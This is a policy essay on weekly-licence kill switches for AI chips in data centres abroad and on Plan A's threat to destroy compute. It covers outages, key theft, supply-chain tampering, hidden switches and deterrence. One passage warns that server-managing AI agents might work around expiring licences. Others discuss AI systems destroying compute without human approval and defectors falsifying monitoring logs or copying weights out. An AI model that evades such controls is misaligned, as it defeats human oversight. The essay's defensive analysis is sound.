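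The affected computers were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and the insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Many computers crashed again whenever they restarted, so they couldn't download the corrected file, and technicians had to repair them by hand. After ten days, about 99% of the usual number of computers were back online.

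The 100,000 chips in H would all run the same licensing firmware. If a bad version stopped them and each of the 1,400 racks needed two hours of a technician's time, 20 technicians working around the clock would take almost six days to restore them, and about $17 million of work would be lost. The harm would be far greater if every accelerator in the world had the same switch. At the value assumed for H's chips, 15 million H100-equivalents would do over $430 million of work a day.

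The usual defence is a staged release, which CrowdStrike adopted for such files after the outage. H's operator could install each version on 1% of the chips and wait two days before installing it on the rest. This would catch a fault that appears at once, but not one that is triggered only at a certain date or count.

Firmware licensing also makes recovery harder. The chips must reject older versions, or H could reinstall firmware from before the switch, so technicians couldn't go back to the last version that worked. They would need a new one, and if updates require signatures from several governments, those governments would have to approve it quickly while the site was down. The chips could instead keep accepting the previous version until the new one had run for a month, but if the new version fixed a security hole, H could reopen the hole during that month by reinstalling the old version.

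### Hospitals, and gentler ways to stop

NVIDIA points out that its processors are built into CT scanners, MRI machines and the systems that track aircraft by radar. Triggering a kill switch in those machines could kill people. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing from such controls. That exemption would cover a scanner, but it wouldn't protect a hospital whose staff used an AI model running in a disabled data centre. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that the March 2026 drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites caused regional outages, so customers far from the buildings also lost services.

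The parties could make a shutdown gentler, but H would then gain more from a seizure. The table shows how much work H could do in the first year if it seized the site just after a renewal, using the earlier illustrative prices. Except in the second row, all the chips renew together and have nine days left at the seizure.

| What happens after the last renewal | Equivalent days of full operation | Operations | Value |
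|---|---|---|---|
| All chips stop after nine days | 9 | 3.1 × 10^25 | $26 million |
| Staggered licences: a seventh of the chips stop each day | 5.5 | 1.9 × 10^25 | $16 million |
| All chips slow to 1% after nine days | 12.6 | 4.3 × 10^25 | $36 million |
| 2,000 chips are exempt and the rest stop | 16 | 5.6 × 10^25 | $46 million |
| A 14-day grace period follows the nine days | 23 | 7.9 × 10^25 | $66 million |
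| After nine days, a tenth of the chips stop each week | 40.5 | 1.4 × 10^26 | $117 million |
| All chips slow to 10% after nine days | 45 | 1.5 × 10^26 | $128 million |

The weekly stages would let H do more than four times as much computing as a plain stop would. They would also allow over 10^26 operations, enough for a training run that the 2023 US order, since revoked, would have covered. In a slowdown between rivals, the time to respond might shrink to hours by 2040, so even a short grace period could defeat the purpose.

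Slowing every chip to 1% would be of little use to a hospital, because a reply that normally took five seconds would take more than eight minutes. Keeping 1,000 chips at full speed and stopping the others would be better. Those 1,000 chips could run about 60 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

With ordinary licences, the parties would have to exempt particular chips, which H could then use for anything. In about two weeks, 2,000 of them could do the 10^24 operations needed to fine-tune a large model. If the exemption covered a list of services instead of a fixed number of chips, H would also have a reason to move the computing for every clinic and waterworks to the site, since S would then hesitate to shut the site down.

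For H's site, staggered licences and a small fixed exemption seem the best compromise. Hospitals and utilities should also have a second supplier outside the site and practise switching to it twice a year. If the switch works, the parties could drop the exemption. The assessor should watch one of these exercises, because an untested backup may still depend on the site, for example to check passwords.

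### Stolen keys and deceived signers

Chips will accept a thief's orders as genuine if the thief has enough keys. The owner of a key may not notice the theft. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at the US State Department and about twenty other organisations. The State Department found the intrusion from unusual entries in its own logs. A US government review board later reported that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key, which dated from 2016 and should have been retired.

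A shared public log would help expose a stolen key. Each government would record every licence it signed, and the site would record every licence it received, so any mismatch would be visible. The log would not stop a forged shutdown order, which takes effect in seconds.

H and S could remove that danger by relying on licences alone, with no shutdown orders. A thief with enough keys could then keep chips running but could not stop them. An attacker who wanted to stop them would have to block renewals for more than two days, and people would notice. S would lose the ability to cancel a licence early, which is a modest loss because H could block the message anyway. Under Plan A, the loss would be serious because each side might need to act within hours.

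An attacker can also deceive the people who use the keys instead of stealing the keys. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign large transfers. The thieves had broken into a developer's computer at the company that supplied the signing software and made the signers' screens show an ordinary transfer while they approved a different one. The FBI blamed North Korea. All the signatures were genuine, so requiring more of them would not have helped if everyone had used the same software.

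The keyholders should therefore use signing programs from different suppliers and check each message on a second device that has no network connection. This is practical if they sign one allocation a week for the whole site. Under Petrie's embedded design, the machines that sign individual licences would also need limits that they could not raise themselves.

Threats and bribes are harder to detect, because an official who has been threatened or bribed still produces a valid signature. Each government can protect against a single insider by requiring two officials from different agencies to act together. If a government gives in to pressure, only the other governments can block the decision.

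### A host with its own laboratory

After a seizure, H could work on the chips for as long as it wanted. Ansari sorts attackers into commercial firms, well-resourced private groups and states. Firms mostly look for mistakes in software. Private groups might also measure a chip's electricity use to learn its secrets, or disturb its power supply to cause errors. A state may have laboratories that can open a chip and alter individual circuits.

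Laboratory work of the last kind is slow. If each chip took a day and H had 20 workbenches, all 100,000 would take nearly 14 years, and the chips would be worthless by then. H would do much better with a software flaw, because it could use one discovery on every chip. Such a flaw is the main danger for H's present accelerators, which would rely on firmware.

The risk from H opening a chip also depends on whether the chip holds a private key. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting that key as the main security problem in verifying location, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's position. A chip that only checks licences can use public keys, so opening one would not let H sign licences for the others.

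Ansari argues that hardware controls can be breakable, as long as an attack would cost private parties more than compliance and an attack by a state would leave evidence that inspectors could find later, as in nuclear inspections. This standard suits a country that wants to appear to be keeping its promises, but not H, which has little left to hide once it has openly seized a data centre and sent the inspectors home. S therefore needs chips that stay locked for as long as they are valuable.

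The sealed enclosures proposed for flexible guarantees would come closer to this, but an earthquake or a burst coolant pipe might trigger every enclosure in a hall at once and destroy the chips. Replacing 10,000 chips at about $30,000 each would cost about $300 million. The assessor should ask for shock, heat and leak tests on complete racks.

H could also be the victim of sabotage aimed at the building. Help Net Security lists attacks on cooling and power controls among the ways to degrade a rival's computing, and notes that they leave less evidence of who was responsible than a physical strike does. If the chips stopped during a dispute, H might blame the keyholders for something a third country had done. The licence log would help to show whether the keyholders were responsible, provided somebody kept a copy outside H.

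### Changes made before delivery

Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat through supply-chain tampering than through laboratory attacks. Someone who altered the chips' design, manufacture or packaging could put the same hidden feature into an entire production run. The feature might let H's friends ignore the licences, or let one government stop the chips on its own. It might give no sign until someone used it.

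Signatures offer little protection against tampering that happens before signing. In 2020 the American software company SolarWinds signed and distributed updates to which Russian intelligence had secretly added code, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The usual defence is to have separate teams build the firmware from the same source code and compare the results before any government signs. This comparison does not work for chips, because two factories do not produce identical circuits.

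### Attacks by capable AI systems

An AI system could help with most of the attacks above. For example, an attacker could use a model like Anthropic's Mythos 5 to look for security flaws. Engineers can fix a known flaw in firmware, but not one in the circuits or in a signature method built into them. Ansari notes that if a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes unsafe, the owner has to replace the hardware, and lists quantum computers as a long-term threat to the off-switch design. The designers should therefore choose a signature method that they expect to stay secure for as long as the chips are in use.

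The models running at the site pose a separate problem. Operators increasingly let AI agents manage their servers, and an agent told to prevent interruptions might treat an expiring licence as a fault to work around. The company should give such agents no access to the signing machines or to the records of how much permission each chip has left, and people should approve the weekly total. Scher and Thiergart list highly capable AI among the core difficulties in verifying any agreement. The assessor should recommend a new review every year, because a system that withstood the attacks of 2026 might not be safe in 2030.

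### Is the switch itself a vulnerability?

Nvidia thinks these problems are a reason not to build a switch at all. Its chief security officer, David Reber, made this case in August 2025, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Security engineers try to layer protections so that no single flaw can bring down a system, but a switch built into the hardware would be a flaw the owner could never remove. Nvidia distinguishes this from a phone's remote-wipe feature, which is optional and controlled by the user.

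Its historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls but let officials recover the keys. Its encryption method was classified, and in 1994 an outside researcher, Matt Blaze, found a flaw in the part that gave the government access. Few people bought it.

Clipper failed even though two US agencies each held half of every key. Both agencies belonged to the same government, so foreign buyers had no reason to trust two agencies more than one. The comparison is also imperfect because the Clipper chip let officials listen to private calls, while a licence only lets governments stop a machine. A flaw in the licence check could cause an expensive outage but would not by itself reveal a customer's data.

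Designers of multi-government switches had already proposed answers to some of this. Petrie and colleagues, who would divide approval among several parties, recommended building the processor that checks the rules from open-source designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, so that anyone could examine them. Such a switch's design would be public and its control shared, but it would still be permanent, and outside experts can miss flaws. Ansari recalls that researchers repeatedly found weaknesses in SGX, Intel's protected area for sensitive programs, after it was in use. Ansari also says nobody has worked out in detail how to distribute the power to disable chips among several countries.

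I find Nvidia's objection strongest against a shutdown command held by one government.

If a single government held the key, a thief who stole it could stop every chip at once. A system of licences from several governments would fail more slowly and more visibly. Under either design, though, one faulty update could stop every chip.

American legislators have tried to keep kill switches out of the Chip Security Act. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for it, says that the text "explicitly forbids" them. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as requiring a kill switch. A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, and another law could require it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a critic of the bill, warned that tracking mechanisms could themselves create vulnerabilities. It also noted that the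 version it reviewed would have the Commerce Department assess whether to add further mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch.

### China and the H20

Nvidia published its statement days after China had accused it of selling chips with such a switch. Fortune (2025) reported that China's internet regulator summoned the company on 31 July 2025 over concerns that the H20, a less advanced processor that Nvidia sold in China, could be tracked and turned off remotely. According to TRT World, the regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature.

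The same evening, Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone remote access or control. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator wanted an explanation and supporting documents, and a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

Within weeks, Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government or national-security work, as Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August. Later that month Nvidia told some suppliers to stop producing the chip, according to Quartz. In September the regulator told Alibaba and other companies to cancel their orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Several had expected to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses*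 (2025).

In January 2026 China relaxed its position and allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200 as it tried to balance its need for AI chips against its wish to develop its own, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. So fear of a hidden switch was probably not China's only motive in 2025. But Chinese officials could discourage sales without proving that a switch existed, and Nvidia had no quick way to rule one out.

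The suspicion also had some basis, because a chip can reveal its location without any hidden part. Kellerman describes a start-up that located an H100 to within 500 kilometres using publicly available products from Google and Nvidia.

### Looking for a hidden switch

A government that agreed to a shared switch would also want to know that the chip had no second one. Nvidia's monitoring software can only partly show this. When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it said that customers would be able to read the code of the program installed on their servers, and that the program could report on the chips but not change their settings. Martin reports that the software now monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. It can also check that a chip is genuine and unaltered, but according to Nvidia's technical description, this check does not cover the generation of chips that includes the H100,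 and it uses the company's own verification service. A government that distrusted Nvidia would therefore learn only that a chip matched Nvidia's records.

Running the chip and watching for odd behaviour would not rule out a hidden switch. The switch might respond only to one particular 128-bit number, and trying every possible number at 10^15 guesses a second would take about ten million billion years. Inspectors would have to examine how the chip was made and everything around it that could stop it from running.

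| What to inspect | What this could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit designs and firmware source code | A command or key that one party controls | Anything added later |
| Firmware that each government builds for itself and compares with the installed version | Code added before release | Changes to the circuits |
| Finished chips, picked at random and taken apart | Circuits that are not in the design | Very small changes, and altered chips outside the sample |
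| Network cards, power controllers and the processors that manage each server | Other ways to stop the machine | Parts swapped after the inspection |
| Every later update and repair | A switch added after acceptance | Work that nobody recorded |

Taking chips apart is the hardest of these checks. One of Petrie's security blocks has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so a hidden copy would occupy about a two-millionth of an H100. If the manufacturer had altered every chip, inspectors would need to take apart only one, provided they recognised the change. If somebody had altered 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Destroying that sample would cost about $9 million. If only one chip in a thousand had been altered, the chance would fall to 26%, although a switch in so few chips could do much less harm.

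Inspectors could also try to keep orders from reaching a hidden switch by disconnecting the site and letting in only licences. But a licence contains a signature, which looks like random digits and could conceal a second message. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered this problem in the late 1970s, when the United States was considering signed messages to help verify a missile treaty with the Soviet Union. Disconnecting the site also would not stop a hidden timer from triggering the switch.

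Nvidia would be reluctant to show its designs to foreign governments, which might pass them to competitors. Britain tried to solve a similar problem with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. From 2010, a centre in Banbury, which Huawei paid for and British intelligence helped to oversee, examined Huawei's products for British networks. In 2018, after the centre had had access to Huawei's software for eight years, its oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the inspectors could not confirm that the source code they had read was the code running in the equipment. The circuits of an AI chip are much harder to inspect than software.

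## Judging whether the threat would hold in a crisis

Suppose H and S have signed the clause, the chips need weekly licences, and nobody has tampered with the chips. The threat could still fail if a government noticed a breach too late or took too long to respond. It could also fail if responding would hurt that government more than the breach did, and the other side might have counted on that from the start.

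### A breakdown in country H, stage by stage

On a Friday evening, the government of S orders the company to stop serving users in H. Hospitals and ministries see error messages within minutes, but H's officials can't tell whether the cause is an order or a technical fault. They could ask their embassies to try the same models from abroad. They would have learned little from that test in June 2026, when an American order aimed at foreigners led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. If S forbids the company to discuss the order, H may need several days to find out what happened.

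During those days the company can delete its model weights and call its engineers home, so waiting hurts H if it wants a working site. But waiting can also keep H from seizing the site unnecessarily. The June controls ended after 18 days, and a government that had sent in its police during the first week would have taken a $5.3 billion site over a dispute that would soon end.

Suppose H ignores the notice period in its contract and seizes the site on the seventh day. S learns of this quickly because it loses contact with the site, although a broken cable would look the same at first. S then refuses to sign more licences and asks the three outside governments to refuse as well. Two of them must agree. If licence renewals are staggered, the first chips stop two days after the seizure and the last after nine. If the outside governments wanted more time to negotiate, they could sign for another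 week, which would let H do extra work worth up to $20 million.

| Stage | Time it takes | What causes the delay | Who gains from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Minutes | Users have to notice and report the loss | Hardly anyone |
| Proof | 1 to 5 days | An order and a fault look alike | The company, which can delete weights and recall staff |
| Decision | 1 to 7 days | H's ministers disagree about the cost | The company, though H avoids acting on a false alarm |
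| Seizure | Hours | Police must cut the links before they enter | The company, if it still has a connection |
| Refusal of licences | Up to 2 days before the first chips stop | Outside governments check H's story and S's | H |
| Effect | 2 to 9 days after the seizure | Chips use up their remaining permission | H, if its software is ready |
| Response | Weeks to years | Sanctions, talks and arbitration | Whichever side can better do without the site |

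The times for proof and decision are guesses, but only a large error in them would change the result. H would need months to get its own software running, so the days it gains after the seizure would help it little. If H instead followed the contract, no administrator would take over any chips until day 134, and neither government would have lost anything decisive by then.

### The dry-tinder problem

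Rivals in a slowdown could not tolerate such delays. Forethought compares the compute that would pile up under Plan A to dry tinder stacked inside a city with a fire outside its gates. If the deal collapsed, the extra chips would make a race to superintelligence much faster. Plan A also requires companies to publish their algorithms, including those regulators consider too dangerous to use, so a government that broke the deal could adopt all the banned techniques at once.

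Suppose inspectors need 6 hours to notice a breach, leaders need 12 to agree on a response, and troops need another 12 to reach the data centres. By the earlier estimates, the race would last two to six weeks in 2033, so this 30-hour response would take up less than a tenth of it. In 2040 the race would last between 14 hours and four and a half days. The response would take up more than a quarter of the longer estimate, and under the shorter one the race would end before the troops arrived.

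An attack halfway through might also achieve less than it seemed to. Forethought expects a defector to copy its weights and new methods out of the data centres continually, so that it would lead the race to rebuild. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte. A link of 10 gigabits a second could copy that in under 15 minutes. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy of a model is gone.

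Forethought divides its objection into detection, destruction and the will to destroy. On detection, it fears that a defector would attack the monitoring equipment, perhaps using millions of expert-level AIs to search for flaws. It proposes that AI systems worldwide refuse to help with such searches, but acknowledges that this could hinder honest engineers, who must also look for weaknesses to strengthen the monitoring.

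Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plan A would rely on openness for detection. Research data centres would publish their activity logs as they worked, so rival companies and foreign governments could all look for danger at once. Monthly audits, he said, would give a company a month between visits to misbehave. He also argued that a secret project could have only about 1% of the world's compute. If a project that small could reach superintelligence in two years, the large open projects could do it in months, so the secret one would not be the main worry.

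This deals well with a company that cheats in a hidden bunker or acts recklessly in full view. It doesn't deal with falsified logs that look normal, which is the case Forethought has in mind. The parties would need a way to check the logs without relying on the same equipment, such as comparing them with each building's electricity use.

Forethought warns that a threat of destruction might fail because a defector might have secretly disabled the chips' shutdown mechanism, or might fly in troops to defend its data centres while disrupting the other side's forces. Kokotajlo's plan partly addresses the disabled mechanism, since the rival could still send soldiers to the site. Forethought would ban the United States from having any military presence near its data centres or the country hosting them, to keep its troops from defending the sites. That could be a large concession by the United States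 for sites in Mongolia, because American forces in South Korea are about 2,000 kilometres from the Mongolian capital, while China has no comparable bases near Canada to give up.

Forethought worries most that governments would be unwilling to carry out the destruction. Fear of retaliation deters a nuclear power from attacking. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a government from punishing a rival it caught cheating, because it would expect to lose its own data centres if it destroyed the rival's. The penalty would also cover chip factories and robots, and companies would lobby hard against it. Forethought points out that Nvidia has already got export controls on its chips lifted, with far less at stake.

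Kokotajlo wants the costs to be high, so that governments don't use the threat in lesser disputes, but he described to 80,000 Hours how the threat could fail. In his scenario, after some years the United States has a new president who strongly favours AI, and some American companies say they can now see a very safe way to reach superintelligence. Other governments doubt it, but they think things will probably be fine and don't want to ruin their economies over a danger that may never come. The United States expects them not to carry out the threat, and goes ahead. Kokotajlo still prefers this to the present course, because the world would have had several more years to study the problem, and because governments that expected to be conquered would have used the switch.

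How much the dry tinder matters therefore depends on what would happen without a deal. For someone who thinks an uncontrolled race is 99% likely to end in extinction, a faster race adds almost no risk. Forethought contrasts this with a world where compute shortages would have prevented an intelligence explosion and the risk was only 10%. If Plan A failed in that world, it could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

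Forethought's alternative, freezing hardware while software improves, would also be easier to reverse. Governments that froze hardware first could add chips later if they came to trust the monitoring and the switches. If they instead built chips first and then found that the switches did not work, they would have to persuade owners to scrap very expensive data centres and factories.

Forethought suggests that AI systems should carry out the destruction without human approval. This would remove the temptation to hesitate, but a system could attack by mistake. If it had a 1-in-100,000 chance each day of mistaking innocent activity for a breach, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in ten years would be about 3.6%. If the chips needed weekly or daily licences, a system could pause them without human approval, and people would decide on any permanent action.

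### Data centres in a third country

Plan A would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, because attacks there seem less likely to start a world war than missile strikes near Washington. An attack on a remote site abroad would kill fewer of the owner's citizens, if any, and the owner would be less likely to mistake it for the start of a wider one. The owner would also have agreed in advance that the site could be lost.

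Geography also makes the threat more credible. Mongolia borders only China and Russia, so American reinforcements would have to cross the airspace of one of them. Chinese troops could reach the American sites in Mongolia by road, and American troops could reach the Chinese sites in Canada just as easily. This partly answers Forethought's concern that a defector would defend its data centres, but each side could also take the other's sites at any time, even if neither had cheated.

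The two safeguards in Plan A could undermine each other. If American chips needed only China's codes to keep running, and Chinese troops captured them undamaged, China could go on using them. The plan relies on the American staff to destroy the chips before they are captured, perhaps with an hour's warning and no orders from home. A safer design would require codes from both countries, so that captured chips would stop when their licences ran out.

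The number of codes also affects what the host could do. If the American chips needed only Chinese codes, Mongolia could not run them alone, but it could offer to hand the sites over to China, the only buyer able to use them. If the chips needed codes from both China and the United States, Mongolia would have no working machines to sell, but it could still sell a delay. In 2040, a host might decide the outcome by closing its roads and airports for 14 hours.

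Spreading the data centres over several countries would reduce each host's power, but a single refusal could still protect a large amount of compute. If five hosts held equal shares of the new compute and each independently had a 10% chance of refusing to let the enforcing side in, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. At least a fifth of the new compute would then survive. After the 100-fold growth that Forethought expects by 2033, a fifth would be about 20 times the compute that existed before the deal.

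Hosts already take sides in exchange for chips. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres to get Nvidia's processors, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington turned such investments into a "loyalty test" and then also used the sites for its military. A host that has taken sides is no longer neutral, and its partner's enemies may treat it as that partner's ally.

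### The attacks on Gulf data centres

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli air strikes, in which neither the UAE nor Bahrain had taken part. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf were out for more than 24 hours.

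It is harder to establish what Iran hit in April. On 2 April its Revolutionary Guard announced attacks on an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres in Dubai* (2026). Dubai denied the attack on Oracle. Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai* reported that Bahrain confirmed a hit on Batelco, a telecoms company that works with AWS. AWS divides its Bahrain region into availability zones, groups of data centres that are meant to fail separately. It lost a second zone that month, and the whole region went offline.

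The damage lasted much longer than the first outages. On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and said it would next report on Bahrain in early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). AWS told users in a notice that most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

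Drones can thus disable a data centre for more than half a year, even when the attacker doesn't aim at the servers. But Iran took until April to knock one region of one company offline, and the customers moved elsewhere. Iran was probably not trying to destroy everything at once, so a great power with a prepared plan could do better. It would still have to hit every large site within hours to stop a race in 2040.

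The strikes offer less evidence on whether attacks in third countries prevent wars, because a war was already under way. But they show that a host can be harmed in a conflict between other countries. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used the buildings it hit. RUSI also lists damage to the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest among Iran's likely aims. Brookings says no agreement with a host can guarantee the machines' physical safety.

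On 3 April an Iranian Revolutionary Guard general published a satellite image of Stargate UAE, the $30 billion first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, and threatened to strike the site if the United States bombed Iran's power and desalination plants. The threat was believable because Iran had already hit data centres and had little invested in the Gulf's AI industry.

Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Iran wanted to make investors hesitate and failed. Construction has continued, but The Straits Times, citing six unnamed people, reported in September that the UAE was redesigning the project. The new design would probably replace the single campus with a network of sites around the country, some of them underground, and add missile interceptors and jamming equipment. The developer, G42, said only that work was going as planned and that it kept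 the details under review.

This kind of redesign is sensible protection against Iran, but it would be a problem for any bargain that depends on data centres being easy to destroy. Plan A's parties would have to forbid each other from building the bunkers and air defences that ordinary owners now want. That would leave the sites exposed to every other country with drones.

### What using the switch would cost its holder

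A threat is believable if carrying it out would leave the holder better off than doing nothing. Suppose that the company stops serving H, and H can respond by cutting the power to a quarter of the chips or to all of them. Each response has a cost for H, in compensation and lost investment, and some chance of bringing access back. H's expected loss is the cost of the response plus whatever it still expects to lose from missing access:

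expected loss = cost of responding + (1 − chance that access returns) × value of access

The figures below are invented, except for the $5.3 billion that H might owe for permanently disabling the whole site, which is the starting point for the cost of that option. The last three columns show H's expected loss, in billions of dollars, for three possible values of the access it has lost.

| H's response | Cost to H | Chance that access returns | Access worth 0.2 | Access worth 10 | Access worth 60 |
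|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | **0.2** | 10 | 60 |
| Disable a quarter of the chips | 1.5 | 30% | 1.6 | **8.5** | 43.5 |
| Disable all the chips | 6 | 40% | 6.1 | 12 | **42** |

H should do nothing if it has lost access worth only $0.2 billion, but should disable a quarter of the chips if it has lost access worth $10 billion. In the second case, a threat to disable all the chips would not be believable, because carrying it out would leave H worse off than accepting the breach, so a smaller threat would be more convincing. On these figures, disabling all the chips is better for H than doing nothing only when access is worth more than $15 billion, and better than disabling a quarter only when access is worth more than $45 billion.

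S is in a much stronger position if H seizes the site. The company has already lost its income from the machines, so S gives up almost nothing by refusing licences. S would refuse even if it saw only a small chance that H would return the site. But S still needs two outside governments to refuse with it, and they may want to protect their trade with H.

The destruction in Plan A is at the other extreme. Suppose that destroying the compute would have a 50% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and that a leader considered the catastrophe as bad as losing 20 years of national output. If the destruction cost half a year's output, the leader should act on any chance of catastrophe above 5%. If it cost three years' output, the chance would have to exceed 30%.

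The economy would depend more on AI with every year of the slowdown, so destroying compute would do more harm. The threat would therefore become harder to believe as the time to respond shrank. In Kokotajlo's story of the called bluff, governments that put the risk at 10% would have stopped the United States early in the slowdown but not late in it.

Barnett addresses the same doubt about whether leaders would be willing to enforce a limit on AI, arguing that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI developers would probably be worried enough to punish others. This is plausible for the leaders who sign the deal, but their successors would inherit the switch and might not share the worry. Forethought expects that public support for a pause could fade as well.

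Pausing the chips would do far less damage than destroying them, since a week without licences would lose only a week of output. Leaders could therefore act on weaker evidence, and others would be more likely to believe their threats. But governments would also be more willing to use a less damaging switch in ordinary disputes, which Kokotajlo wants to avoid.

### The temptation to act early

A holder that thinks its switch may soon stop working has a reason to use it now, even against a partner that has kept its word. Suppose the holder would lose 10 units by using the switch and 100 units if its partner betrayed it, and that the switch prevents 80% of the loss from betrayal. Suppose also that the holder thinks its partner is 50% likely to betray it at some point.

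If the holder acts at once, it loses 10 and still has a 50% chance of losing the remaining 20, for an expected loss of 20. If it waits, and there is a 20% chance that the switch will be dead when needed, a betrayal would mean a loss of 30 if the switch worked and 100 if it did not. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.5 × (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100), or 22, so the holder should act at once. If the chance of a dead switch were 10%, the expected loss from waiting would be 18.5, and the holder should wait. The two options break even when the chance of a dead switch is about 14%.

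Greater trust would reverse this result. If the holder thought betrayal only 10% likely, it would lose 12 by acting at once. It would lose at most 10 by waiting, even if the switch were certain to fail, so it would have no reason to strike first.

A holder could become nervous because of a rumour that the partner's laboratories had found a way round the licence check, new air defences around a site, or an election. H might become nervous on learning that the company was finishing a large data centre at home, because losing the site in H would then hardly matter to the company. None of these is a breach, but each could set off a crisis.

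Regular tests would help. Each month the keyholders could let the licences lapse on 100 chips chosen at random and have inspectors confirm that they stopped. If the switch no longer worked in one chip in 20, inspectors would find at least one failure in 99.4% of tests. The tests would not reveal a bypass that the partner had prepared but not yet installed, so some of the fear would remain.

### Deterrence by sabotage

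Governments might try to deter one another without any of these arrangements. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence by sabotage, which they argue states can already carry out, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction and think it could be stable if states maintained it carefully. They recommend agreeing on escalation ladders, putting data centres far from cities and letting rivals see into them.

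Sabotage has some advantages over Plan A. It doesn't require governments to sign a treaty, find a host country or wait years for new chips. A cyberattack that spoils one training run requires little sacrifice from the attacker, so by the reasoning above, it is believable as a threatened response to a moderate provocation. The attacker also doesn't have to give up its own compute, although the victim may retaliate.

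The weaknesses are mostly in timing and visibility. An attacker can't demonstrate a cyberweapon without revealing the vulnerability it exploits, so the victim may not believe the threat until it is too late. The attacker also has a strong incentive to act early, because a routine update could make the weapon useless. And a training run that fails through secret sabotage looks much like one that fails by accident, so the victim might start again without realising that the failure was a warning.

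Missiles would leave no such doubt, but they would hit the rival's own territory, which is the danger that siting data centres in third countries is supposed to reduce. The legality of a strike would also be unclear. RUSI explains that a data centre with both civilian and military users can be a lawful target if the military benefit outweighs the civilian harm, but that an attacker usually can't tell who is using it.

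Barnett's reply about willing leaders is also weaker here. States that sign a slowdown have shown that they fear superintelligence by restraining their own AI development. A state that threatens sabotage while its own companies race ahead has shown only that it doesn't want to lose, so its rival may conclude that it would accept second place rather than go to war.

Friedman, a critic of Plan A, objects that making infrastructure vulnerable does not necessarily make relations stable, and the objection applies equally to sabotage. The nuclear comparison can mislead here, because nuclear deterrence stayed stable partly through submarines and hardened silos that could survive a first strike, and data centres have no equivalent. A government that expects to lose its compute in a crisis gains by moving first, unless the other side's ability to respond would survive the attack. Licences are somewhat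 better in this respect, since a keyholder that has lost all its own data centres can still refuse to sign licences.

### When the threat is believable

A threat must also come with an assurance that the partner can avoid the penalty by keeping its promise, or end the penalty by returning to the deal. Without that assurance, a partner under suspicion has nothing to gain by complying. The table applies this condition and four others to three of the threats.

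| Condition | H disables the site after losing access | S and the outsiders stop the chips after a seizure | Plan A's rivals destroy each other's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holder can prove the breach in time | Yes, within days, and days are enough | Yes, almost at once | Plausible in 2033, doubtful by 2040 |
| The means will still work | Yes, since H controls the power | Only if regular tests succeed and H has no bypass | Uncertain if a defector has prepared |
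| Other governments will do their part | H needs none | Two of three outsiders must refuse | The host must let troops in |
| Acting costs the holder less than it saves | Only if the lost access is very valuable, or the step is small | Almost always | Only if leaders think catastrophe fairly likely |
| The partner can end the penalty by complying | Yes, H can restore the power | Yes, licences can resume | No, the chips are gone |

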